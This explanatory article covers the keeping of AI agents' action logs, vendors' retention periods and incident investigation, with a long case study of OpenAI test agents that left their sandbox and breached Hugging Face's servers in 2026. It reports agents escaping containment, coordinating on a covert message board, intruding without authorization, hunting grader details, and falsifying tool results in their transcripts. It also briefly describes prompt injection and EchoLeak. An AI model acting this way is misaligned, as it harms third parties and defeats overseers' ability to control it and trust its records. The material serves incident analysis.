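# Keeping and reviewing the action logs of AI agents

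## What an agent's action log contains, who holds it and for how long

An AI agent is a software system, built around a language model, that carries out tasks by acting on other systems. It runs commands, edits files, browses websites and sends messages, often through dozens of steps that no person approves individually. As the agent works, the software around it records many of these steps in an action log, which contains what the agent received, reasoned, did and got back, with times and identifiers. A transcript is the part of the log that covers one run of one agent, in order.

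When an agent destroys data, leaks a password or enters a system without permission, the action log is usually the main evidence of how it happened. The log is rarely all in one place. The developer, the company that trains the model (the "provider" in EU law), holds part of it. The deployer, the organization that uses the agent and is often the developer's customer, holds another part. Other companies whose services the agent used hold the rest. Anyone who holds a copy and can delete it or refuse access to it is a custodian of the log. A custodian may also be the party that an inquiry would blame.

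Outsiders see very little of this material. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that public databases of AI incidents draw on news articles and voluntary reports and contain no activity logs, system details or information about the tools an agent used.

### The records of one run

Suppose an engineer at an online shop asks a coding agent to speed up a slow sales report. The agent's program runs in a terminal on her laptop, and the model runs on its developer's servers. The agent looks through the shop's code, reads a web page of advice, installs a package (ready-made code) from a public registry, and then deletes a column from a table in the live database. Some weeks later, the shop finds that thousands of old orders have no delivery address. The engineer may have asked for this without realizing it. The web page or the package may have carried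 hidden instructions, the model may have made a mistake, or somebody else may have changed the table that day. Each record of what happened can help check only some of these explanations.

The log starts with the prompts. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the maker of the product sends to the model with every request, and the user prompt is what the engineer typed. The user prompt is stored on the engineer's laptop and, for a time, on the developer's servers. The maker of the product holds the authoritative text of the system prompt. An investigator who has both prompts can establish what instructions the agent had, but not what the engineer meant, because a request to "slim down the orders table" has more than one reasonable reading.

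A complete transcript also includes the files, the web page and the output of earlier commands that the agent read, because all of it enters the model's input. The transcript preserves the page as the agent received it, even if the site's owner has since changed it. It would also show a prompt injection, which is text that somebody planted in a page or file to divert an agent from its user's instructions. Finding such text proves that it reached the model. It is harder to tell whether the text caused the deletion, and the investigator has to read on to see if the agent's behaviour changed after that point.

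A tool call is a structured request from the model to run something, in this case the install command and the database statement, and the tool result is whatever came back. *Codex CLI Session Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the file that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, writes to the user's own disk for each session. It contains every prompt, model response, tool call and approval decision, each with a time. The shop could use such a file to show that the agent issued the statement and whether the engineer approved it. The file is much weaker evidence of what happened after a command ran. A package's install script can do things that it never prints to the screen, and Ezell and colleagues note that agents may be unable to observe all the logs of the code they execute. The shop holds this copy, which is a drawback for anyone else who has to trust it, because the file is ordinary text on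 a laptop and its owner can edit it.

The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a model writes while working out what to do. It is the most direct record of why the agent acted. A line stating that the address column duplicated another table would suggest a misreading, and a line about following the web page's instructions would suggest an injection. But the trace does not prove the cause. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Turpin and others on stated reasoning that does not reflect how a model reached its answer, and a 2025 paper by Baker and others, who found that penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. The developer holds the raw trace, and often no one else does.

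The scaffolding is the code around the model that assembles prompts, passes tool calls along and applies filters. Its logs can show faults that the model's own inputs and outputs would not, such as a filter that failed to run or an error message that the scaffolding cut off before the model received it. They don't show how the model interpreted the input it did receive. When the program runs on the deployer's own laptops, the deployer can keep the scaffolding logs. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, a manual page for Codex, describes how customers can export such events to their own logging system, including a snippet of each tool's output and whether a person or a setting approved each tool call. The export is off by default, and even when a customer turns it on, Codex leaves out the text of user prompts by default. The developer holds the logs of filters that run on its own servers.

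Host logs are the operating system's record of programs started and files changed, and network logs list the connections a machine made. The deployer holds both when the agent runs on its machines. These logs are useful because the agent's software does not write them. If an install script sent data to an unknown address, for example, the firewall log may be the only record of it. But both logs are poor evidence of whether the agent or its user took an action. An agent on a laptop usually acts under its user's account, so the host log may not separate the agent's commands from the user's. If the traffic is encrypted, the network log shows its destination and time but not its contents.

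The outside services keep their own logs. The registry can record which version of the package somebody downloaded, when, and from what address. The database server can record the statement, the account and the time, if an administrator has turned that logging on. The database log is the best proof that the change happened and of whose credentials made it, and it would clear the agent if the harmful statement came from another account. It does not show why the change was made. OpenAI warns customers of its API (the interface through which other companies' software uses its models) that data sent to third-party services falls under those services' own retention policies. The shop may therefore need logs from a registry with which it has no contract and which has no particular reason to keep them.

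If the engineer runs the agent in the developer's cloud, the developer holds more of the records. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, cloud sessions of its coding agent Claude Code run in virtual machines that Anthropic manages, and all outbound traffic goes through a security proxy for audit logging. Anthropic then holds the host and network records, and the shop can't use them to check the developer's account of events. OpenAI's hosted containers, in which an agent runs code, lose their data when they expire. Resellers can also hold records. When a customer reaches Anthropic's most capable models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the retained prompts and outputs stay in Amazon's or Google's cloud, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

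An agent working on one laptop for a single afternoon can leave evidence with four or five organizations. To put it together, an investigator has to match a database entry to a tool call and the tool call to a model response. This is possible only if the organizations kept accurate times and a shared session identifier.

### What an investigation needs, and what a re-run needs

Ezell and colleagues first distinguish system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors as causes that an investigator has to tell apart. System factors come from how a company built the agent, including its training data and methods, system prompt and scaffolding. Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as an unclear task, a tool with excessive permissions or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, and the paper states that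 the term does not imply a human-like mental state. One cause can lead to another. In the shop's case, an instruction planted on the web page may have got through because the scaffolding had no filter for it, and the model then treated it as if it came from the engineer.

They then list the information that would separate these causes, in three categories. One is activity logs, which are close to what this field also calls action logs. They contain the inputs and outputs of the model and of every scaffolding component, with metadata. User prompts and outside material help only with contextual factors, and scaffolding logs only with system factors, whereas reasoning traces, the model's responses and actions, and the metadata help with all three kinds of cause. The reasoning trace is a particular concern because it is among the most useful items and the one deployers are least likely to have.

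System documentation and access covers the exact model and system version, how the developer trained it, and a log of changes between versions. If the developer had altered the scaffolding two days before the orders lost their addresses, no transcript would show it. Tool information covers which tools and versions the agent had, how it got access to them, and their state before, during and after the run. The shop would need to know how the table was laid out before the change and where the password the agent used came from. The activity log contains much of this information, but not all of it. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent operating a web browser, where snapshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

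Under this proposal, an incident report would include version numbers, basic facts about the tools, and a log from which the reporter has removed sensitive passages. Developers and deployers would keep the complete records, which need not be public, and give them to investigators on request.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak as their worked case. It was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft then fixed. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The public advisories show that the filters failed, but not whether the model mistook the hidden commands for a trusted request or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. These two causes need different repairs. Ezell and colleagues argue that the ingested email, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning trace and the change log of the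 patch would let investigators identify the cause more precisely and judge whether the patch was adequate. Their argument seems right, and EchoLeak illustrates the need for these records, but with only public information they could not test whether the records would have been enough.

Sometimes reading the log is not enough, and investigators want to run the incident again, perhaps without the suspicious web page, to see whether the agent still drops the column. This requires much more than reading the log does. Investigators need the complete inputs, since redacting a prompt changes it. They need the same model version, scaffolding code, runtime environment and settings, such as the temperature (how much chance enters the model's choice of words) and the random seed. The tools must also be in the same state as at the time of the incident, so the shop would need a copy of its database from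 before the change. Finally, investigators need access to the model itself, in severe cases with a partial or full view of its internals, which Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers offer through on-site programmes or special interfaces.

A deployer can supply perhaps half of that list, but not a model version that the developer has retired. If the seed is missing, one re-run that goes well proves little, because the result may be due to chance. An investigator would have to repeat the run many times with and without the page, and compare how often the agent goes wrong.

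### Reasoning traces that the deployer does not receive

The shop might keep every file on every laptop and still lack the reasoning trace. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, states that customers pay for the tokens (words or pieces of words) in which its models reason but cannot see them through the API. An earlier guide, OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, written about o3 and o4-mini, gives safety as the reason and says that users get only a summary of the reasoning. The blog post *What is reasoning* presumes that a simple model redacts and summarizes the reasoning of closed models. If so, an investigator who quotes such a summary is quoting one model's account of another model's reasoning.

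OpenAI chooses which products expose raw reasoning. Its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells programmers how to deal with the full reasoning of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and run, and notes that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer the same feature for now. A user can set Codex to display raw reasoning, but according to OpenAI's manual, the setting has no visible effect with models that do not emit any. A transcript may therefore hold everything the laptop received and still contain no raw reasoning.

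Large customers have at times received even less. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for a product that has since been retired, told business customers that conversations involving the agent would appear in their compliance logs, the export meant for auditors and lawyers, but that individual actions would not. The page listed use of the virtual computer, requests to apps and the chain of thought among the omissions. For a newer product, OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* lists more: run metadata, the agent's messages, metadata about calls to connected services, and the files it produced. The list does not include reasoning, but OpenAI does not present it as complete.

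It is less clear what the developer itself keeps. OpenAI says in its guides that the system discards reasoning tokens after each turn, but this refers to the model's input at the next step, and a copy may still exist on a server. OpenAI's description of the logs it keeps to detect abuse mentions prompts, responses and metadata derived from them, but not reasoning. Either way, the shop can document what its agent did and when, but it must soon ask the developer for the best evidence of why.

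### How long each copy lasts

The retention period is how long a custodian keeps a record before deleting it by rule. At both OpenAI and Anthropic it is usually 30 days, but the count starts at different moments. For ordinary consumer chats, it starts when the user deletes the conversation, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. For Anthropic's business customers on the API, it starts when the data arrives or the model produces it, according to *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. For the models that Anthropic considers most dangerous if misused, *Covered Models* makes 30 days a minimum, with temporary exceptions for some business customers.

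| Product | Default retention | Company page, as of |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then removal within 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | OpenAI, November 18, 2026 |
| Claude, consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then removal within 30 days; up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training | Anthropic, June 14, 2026 |
| OpenAI API | Abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days | OpenAI, November 6, 2026 |
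| Anthropic API | Deletion within 30 days | Anthropic, June 8, 2026 |
| Anthropic's covered models, all platforms | At least 30 days, then automatic deletion | Anthropic, November 24, 2026 |
| Agents on OpenAI's API | Abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days; the agent's stored state until the customer deletes it | OpenAI, November 6, 2026 |
| Claude Code, copy on Anthropic's servers | 30 days; 5 years for consumers who allow training | Anthropic, May 26, 2026 |
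| Claude Code, transcripts on the user's machine | 30 days, adjustable | Anthropic, May 26, 2026 |
| Codex, transcripts on the user's machine | Saved with no set period; the user can switch saving off or cap the file size | OpenAI, June 3, 2026 |

Laws, court orders and safety investigations can lengthen these periods. Some business customers shorten them by contracting for zero data retention. Under these contracts, the developer does not store inputs or outputs after processing them, apart from stated exceptions.

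If the engineer at the shop used Claude Code on default settings under a business plan, her local transcript and Anthropic's copy would both disappear after about a month. The shop noticed the missing addresses after "some weeks", so it may have little time left to save them, or none. Anthropic keeps inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated classifiers flag them as violating its usage policy, and it keeps the classifiers' scores for up to seven years. But dropping the wrong column doesn't violate that policy, so the records of such an accident stay on the ordinary schedule unless a person intervenes. To address some such cases, Ezell and colleagues propose keeping logs longer wherever agents have risky tools or tasks, before anyone has reported an incident.

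Many users do not know about the local deadline. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who had accumulated 379 megabytes of Claude Code logs, called the automatic deletion a nasty default and published a setting that postpones it for 274 years. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, citing The Register, describes a series of complaints from users whose transcripts had disappeared. Anthropic replied that the rule had been in place since launch and that keeping transcripts on disk indefinitely is a security and privacy risk, because they can contain source code and credentials. This is a strong argument, since the file the shop would use to find out what happened to its orders might also contain its database password, which a thief could use.

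Controls for business customers cover less than their names suggest. OpenAI keeps enterprise customers' compliance logs for 30 days and tells those who want them for longer to download them continuously. Anthropic lets enterprise customers set their own retention period for chats and projects, but the setting does not apply to its Managed Agents or to Claude Code in the cloud, so a company may wrongly believe that its retention policy covers its agents. The "audit log" in OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform*, which customers have to switch on, records administrative events such as the creation of a project, so it would be of little help with the orders table.

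How much of a log survives and who reads it depend on custody, secrecy and cost. Whoever holds a log can delete it or refuse access to it, even when it would count against them. Outsiders may also be denied access on the claim that a log contains proprietary, private or classified material. Storing and reading logs takes money and labour.

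## The records of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the production servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI calls it the first known case of an automated group of agents acting offensively without authorization. Both companies had records of the attack, but for about a week afterwards Hugging Face did not know who was responsible, and OpenAI did not know that its records included the attack.

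The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent is given a flaw in a program and must use it to break in and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. The test machines had no direct connection to the internet, but they could install software packages through Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI ran internally. OpenAI meant to isolate agents in separate runs from one another, but they all used the same server. Agents left messages for one another on it and found ways to reach the internet through it.

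### From the first message to the match

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the first message dates from May 12, when an agent in a training run needed a file it could not get and left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents came across such notes the next day and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. Around May 26, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and saw instances of internet access that OpenAI did not allow, but OpenAI does not mention any response.

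On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator access to Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff investigated and found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 4, the agents' traffic brought the server down. On July 5, staff found a user account and plugins that nobody had authorized, which meant that an intruder had administrator-level control. OpenAI took the server offline, brought up a replacement on July 6 and resumed its cyber tests on July 7.

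OpenAI says the board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at the time. Its own responders had described the board correctly on June 27, but their finding did not reach those leaders. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also estimates that the automated monitoring of reasoning traces it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it gives no test results to support this.

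By the evening of July 8, agents had built a new board on the replacement server. On July 10, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online and posted them to the board. Early on July 11, agents retrieved some of a Hugging Face server's own files, and that afternoon they ran their first commands on it. Within another 13 hours, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13.

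Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports the company's statement that an AI agent framework had carried out tens of thousands of automated actions. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data.

On July 19, OpenAI's staff received a new alert about unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. Nothing in it pointed to Hugging Face. While investigating, they found that agents had been storing files, including Hugging Face credentials, in somebody's account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials on July 20. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion into its own systems. It also told OpenAI that its investigators had come across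 the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says his favourite detail is that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials and heard that they no longer worked.

That was 69 days after the first message. The two companies realized they were dealing with the same incident because their records shared a few exact identifiers. If the agents had used fresh credentials and a different storage account for each step, OpenAI might have treated the events of July 19 as a purely internal problem for much longer.

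### What each company could see alone

On July 27, Hugging Face published its own technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The company counts about 17,600 attacker actions that it was "able to recover", from July 9 at 02:28 to July 13 at 14:14 UTC, according to the passage reproduced in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. This is fewer than the "tens of thousands" in its first statement, so either the early figure was imprecise or some actions left no recoverable record.

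Much of this evidence came from logs that the agents had left in a code sandbox, a rented environment for running programs. Agents had broken into the sandbox and used it as a base. It belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, rather than to Hugging Face or OpenAI. Hugging Face reconstructed the agents' actions from these logs, which were its most detailed record of the attacker.

These logs could show which commands the agents ran and what they took, but not why they did it. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a summary in which Hugging Face says that, as far as it could infer, the agent wanted to steal the test solutions instead of solving the challenge. The summary refers to "the agent", in the singular.

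OpenAI's transcripts differ on both points. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt read them at OpenAI's offices for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. An AI classifier reviewed the transcripts of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour. It marked 97 as interested in the scorer, the program that would grade their work, and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Information about the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30.

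Many of these agents had tasks that could not be solved with the flaw they had to use. They had already worked out how to calculate the flags, but in their reasoning they assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting a flag the wrong way. They hoped to find details of the scorer at Hugging Face. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so an agent could have passed just by submitting its calculated flag. Nobody could have worked this out from Hugging Face's logs.

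Hugging Face was partly right, since most of the agents were also after solutions. Wijk and colleagues add that they did not inspect the classifier's work in detail, and OpenAI's own report, which draws on the same kind of transcripts, still describes the agents as looking for answers. The agents' aim matters for preventing similar attacks. If they wanted to steal answers, the answers need better protection. If they attacked a third party to find out how a grader worked, part of the cause was that OpenAI gave them unsolvable tasks and did not enforce a rule they expected it to enforce.

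OpenAI's transcripts were not a complete record either. They recorded what an agent sent out and what came back, but not everything that happened on Hugging Face's machines in between. Wijk and colleagues relied on the two companies' timelines for some of the technical details there. The companies' records could also confirm each other. For example, Hugging Face reported cutting off access on July 13, and the transcripts show agents finding that day that their credentials no longer worked.

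A threat-intelligence team also obtained some of the evidence by chance. The agents used public Hugging Face repositories to store files and pass commands, and the team had been copying such material automatically. According to its report, SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, the team catalogued 544 objects from two repositories and retrieved 510 of them, including tools, command output and stolen files. The uploads cover less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. The team presents its set as original material, in contrast to the two companies' reconstructions. It sells this kind of monitoring, so it has a reason to praise it, but it had no part in the incident to defend.

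### What survived at OpenAI

OpenAI's main evidence was a copy of the message board and a set of transcripts. OpenAI took the copy on July 20. It contained about 20 million files and directories from the part of Artifactory's cache where agents had set up the main board. Agents wrote their messages as directory names and began them with the same two letters so the messages sorted ahead of everything else. About 1.2 million entries began with those letters.

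Most of those 1.2 million entries were fragments. The names had a length limit, so agents cut each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to share it. After putting the pieces together, Wijk and colleagues counted about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files on the board. They could decode 4,489 of the files, and another 1,366 were incomplete or corrupted. With an OpenAI researcher, they also checked the remaining 18.8 million entries, which did not look like messages. Judging by a random sample, over 90% of those entries were by-products of agents cheating on cyber tasks.

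The roughly 1,300 transcripts all included the raw reasoning trace, and most were very long, often many millions of tokens. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. To test how complete this first set was, they picked 15 board messages about the attack, looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one, and found three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then ran a larger test on about 300 messages and concluded that the first set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then searched for every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13 that mentioned the board's location. This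 search produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which were in the first set.

The first search left out most of the evidence, though it looked reasonable and there is no sign that OpenAI meant to hide anything with it. Nobody could have seen the gap from the transcripts alone. It was found because the board was a separate record of the same events.

### What was missing

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end time for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct the action times within the available time and computing power. Wijk and colleagues estimated them from moments when an agent happened to learn the time, for instance because it asked its machine for the date or received a dated reply from a website. They assumed that the steps between two such moments were evenly spaced.

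To check the method, they hid known times and tried to predict them from the others. In about 139,000 attempts, half of the predictions were within about 12 seconds, 99.8% were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. This test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to come in clusters, where prediction is easy. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them. Since it could look up these 20, the exact times probably existed somewhere in its systems but were hard to retrieve for millions of steps.

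An error of a few minutes in the estimated times rarely matters for the overall course of the attack, but it does matter when working out which agents influenced which. At least three agents appear to have developed a way of faking results before the agent whose method later spread over the board. They may have invented it independently, or the estimated times may be wrong.

Other activity was lost when the agents' containers, the closed-off environments in which they ran, were reset. A reset returned an agent to an earlier state and erased the most recent part of its transcript, but the messages it had already posted stayed on the board. One agent noted in its reasoning trace that it did not remember sending some messages under its own name. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets removed 3–4% of what these agents did after they found the board.

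An unknown share of transcripts also end too early. The investigators found messages posted between 30 minutes and three and a half hours after the last entry in the posting agent's transcript. In the longest case, a background program had sent the message, and the agent may already have stopped. Many agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about the same time early on July 12. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they do not know why and did not examine the ends of those transcripts.

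Agents also communicated in places that the copy of the board does not cover. They used other parts of Artifactory, including a smaller board that was active about five hours before the main one, as well as outside services and Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the copy holds at least 95% of the agents' messages on Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues found this consistent with what they saw but did not check it carefully. They judge from their scans of the transcripts that the other channels carried a small minority of the relevant communication.

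The largest gap in the records is the earlier board, which agents used from May until the server failed in July. OpenAI told the investigators that the switch to a new server on July 6 had erased all of the board's messages, but it states in its own report that it preserved the old server's storage on July 5. Both can be true if the live board was lost but a copy of its disk remained. Some record did survive, because OpenAI quotes a message from May 12 and gives the minute an agent posted it. But Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before July 6 and no board activity from June 26 to July 6, and they had to accept OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps occurred in that interval. The period they had agreed to examine also excluded May, most of June and everything after July 13. OpenAI's account of the board's origin and of the events of July 19 has therefore not been independently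 checked.

### How METR estimated what it had

Wijk and colleagues repeated their test on the larger set of transcripts, using more messages. They drew 100 at random from those that agents had posted between July 7 and 13, excluding files. For each message, an AI agent searched all the transcripts for the exact action that had posted it. It found the action for 93 messages. For six others, it identified only the likely author, usually because of a reset or a transcript that ended early. It could not trace the remaining message.

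The investigators estimate that the set includes the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, since 99 of the 100 messages had a known author. They estimate that it contains a bit over 90% of the activity itself, since the relevant part of the transcript was missing for some messages. The separate estimate of losses from resets is consistent with the lower figure.

Because the sample had only 100 messages, the 93 has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, and one untraced message in 100 is compatible with a true share of traceable messages slightly below 95%. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would be missing from both the sample and the transcripts, because OpenAI had selected the transcripts by looking for the board. The sample also could not include messages deleted before July 20.

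Having the records also does not guarantee that they will be read correctly. The investigators left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they report that these agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. The two published reports disagree on some simple facts, such as how many Hugging Face credentials an agent found on the morning of July 10. OpenAI reports 14, while Wijk and colleagues report two.

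### Whether the records were accurate

Agents had the means to alter the board before OpenAI copied it. OpenAI says they forged administrator credentials for Artifactory on July 13, and on July 19 gained control of the machines it ran on. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed. They consider it unlikely that agents changed the board in any way that mattered, partly because agents had little reason to, but they cannot rule it out.

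The investigators explain this doubt mainly by pointing to July 19, when deletion had become fairly easy. But the period of risk was longer, because agents held administrator credentials for a full week before the copy, and the transcripts available to the investigators cover only the first day of that week. The test with 100 messages offers some reassurance about added or forged messages, though not about deleted ones. An invented message would have had no matching action in a transcript, and almost all the messages had an author.

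The board did not verify names, so any agent could post as any other. On July 13, one agent reported that it had impersonated another by accident and set off an unwanted reaction. At least 19 agents then adopted cryptographic signatures, but they signed only 429 messages before the end of that day. The investigators had to use the transcripts to establish who wrote the rest. They found that each name usually belonged to one agent throughout.

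The transcripts have a different weakness, which is that agents falsified some of them. The agents assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would read the transcripts, so many looked for ways to make a transcript show something that had not happened. A strict automated search found clear interest in this among at least 20% of the agents, and looser criteria gave about 50%. Wijk and colleagues found passages where the recorded result of a command was false in at least 96 transcripts, roughly 7% of the set. All were small and obvious tests. The true number is probably somewhat higher, since the search missed cases that the investigators knew of from elsewhere, and more skilful falsification would have been harder to notice.

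OpenAI, by contrast, says that although agents tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and logs, no attempt it observed to manipulate the record of their tool use affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see.

Whether the two accounts conflict depends on what OpenAI means by affecting a log. If it means that no agent changed an entry after the system had stored it, the accounts agree, because Wijk and colleagues found no such case either. Agents often edited log files inside their own containers, but OpenAI recorded the actual transcripts separately, so these edits did not change them. If OpenAI means that its logs accurately recorded what the agents did, it contradicts METR's finding, unless its graders and monitors use a different record from the one the investigators received. OpenAI does not explain which it means, and Wijk and colleagues did not see its report before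 publication.

METR's finding is better supported, with a count, examples and a stated margin of doubt. It is also the one that matters to someone investigating an incident, because a result can be stored unaltered and still be false. Even a tamper-evident log, which reveals later changes to its entries, would have stored the false result without any warning.

The investigators found the false passages largely because the agents left other traces. The transcript showed the steps agents took to prepare a fake result, and agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. The investigators searched for attempts to disguise the reasoning itself and found none. A deployer such as the online shop, which receives tool calls and results but no raw reasoning, would have had much less evidence. To notice that a result was false, it would need a record the agent could not alter, such as the database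 server's own log. Even with the reasoning traces, the investigators discovered the successful fakes only in their last round of work, after OpenAI had supplied the larger set.

### Containment against preservation

Shutting an intruder out of a company's systems often destroys evidence. Wiping a machine removes hidden access but also erases the machine's logs. Deleting a stolen credential or a malicious account loses evidence too, unless somebody has recorded what it was and when it was in use.

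OpenAI had strong reasons to act quickly on July 19 and 20. Its staff stopped the ExploitGym runs, shut down six workloads that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. They wiped and reinstalled the machines they knew were compromised and began to rebuild the whole cluster, including its database and storage. OpenAI copied the board on the same day that it did much of this work, and neither report gives the hour of the copy.

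Leaving the evidence in place would have been dangerous. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found stolen keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's cache, and used them to regain administrator access. Those keys and code were also evidence of the first break-in. The board therefore had to go offline, and the only question was whether OpenAI copied it first.

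OpenAI says it used a controlled process to preserve the agents' files in the Organization 1 account and then remove them from public view. The preserved files included the Hugging Face credentials that connected the two investigations. If the staff had simply deleted everything in the account, they might have lost that connection.

OpenAI says it also kept the old Artifactory server's storage, but it does not mention copying the disks of the compromised machines before reinstalling them. Those disks could have held host logs showing what agents did outside their containers, where a faked result would be easiest to check. In its timeline entry for 17:11 on July 19, OpenAI notes that workloads and storage volumes created by agents were deleted, but it does not say who deleted them. OpenAI says it began shutting down the tests 26 minutes later.

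OpenAI also preserved the research model, but investigators could not use it. By July 25 the company had stopped all training and use of the model and moved the affected versions to restricted storage. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just led an attack on another company, but it meant that Wijk and colleagues could question only GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about one agent in 20. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access to the research model either. Re-running the incident with a solvable task, or without the message board, would have to wait until OpenAI restored access.

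## The terms on which outside investigators read OpenAI's transcripts

Wijk and colleagues had no legal power to demand evidence from OpenAI. They saw only what the company agreed to show them, and the terms of that agreement determined which questions they could answer and how much of their findings they could publish. Two of the three investigators work at METR. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, and worked under contract to METR. They reached their agreement with OpenAI on July 29, nine days after the company learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

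### Questions, dates and exclusions

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions for the investigators. They would establish which models took part and what OpenAI used them for, what instructions the agents had, and in what order the agents took their main actions. They would also look at how the agents reasoned, whether they hid what they were doing, how far they worked together, and whether the ExploitGym benchmark contributed to their behaviour. The first six resemble questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the one about ExploitGym.

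METR had also proposed to examine whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour, but the agreement left these subjects out. The two sides also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The investigators could not examine whether the agents had used the message board to attack anyone other than Hugging Face.

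These exclusions mattered most for the question of causes, because they left the public knowing a good deal about the test's faults but very little about the agents' training. ExploitGym was in scope, so Wijk and colleagues could report its estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into with the required flaw. A researcher also told them that agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This might explain why so many agents acted on requests they found on the board, but the investigators could not follow it up.

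OpenAI also set the dates, June 26 to July 13. It told the investigators that a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory on June 26 and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. Hugging Face also reports cutting off access on July 13, which supports the end date. The investigators relied on OpenAI for the start date because checking it was out of scope.

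### Six days on the premises

OpenAI planned one two-day visit, from the evening of July 29 to the evening of July 31, and later invited the investigators back for August 5–6 and August 15–16. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they requested datasets, which OpenAI's staff assembled. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers about what the data contained.

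The investigators took no payment, in line with METR's policy, but they accepted free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. They estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. This was hardly a fee, because they used it for the investigation, but it meant that OpenAI controlled how fast they could read. The limit was 40 million tokens a minute at first, and OpenAI raised it to 180 million for the second visit and 400 million for the third. The model's cybersecurity filters also interfered with the analysis until OpenAI provided a version without them, which the investigators call crucial to their work.

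The investigators still ran short of time. They used twelve automated searches, each for a different kind of behaviour, on the full set of transcripts, but could not read much of what some of them produced. One of these searches looked for agents evading security checks, which was directly relevant to the agreed question about concealment. For that search, they took examples from an earlier version that covered only about 285 transcripts.

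### What the fuller data changed

The investigators began their first visit with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and the complete set of 1.2 million entries, which arrived late on the last day. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

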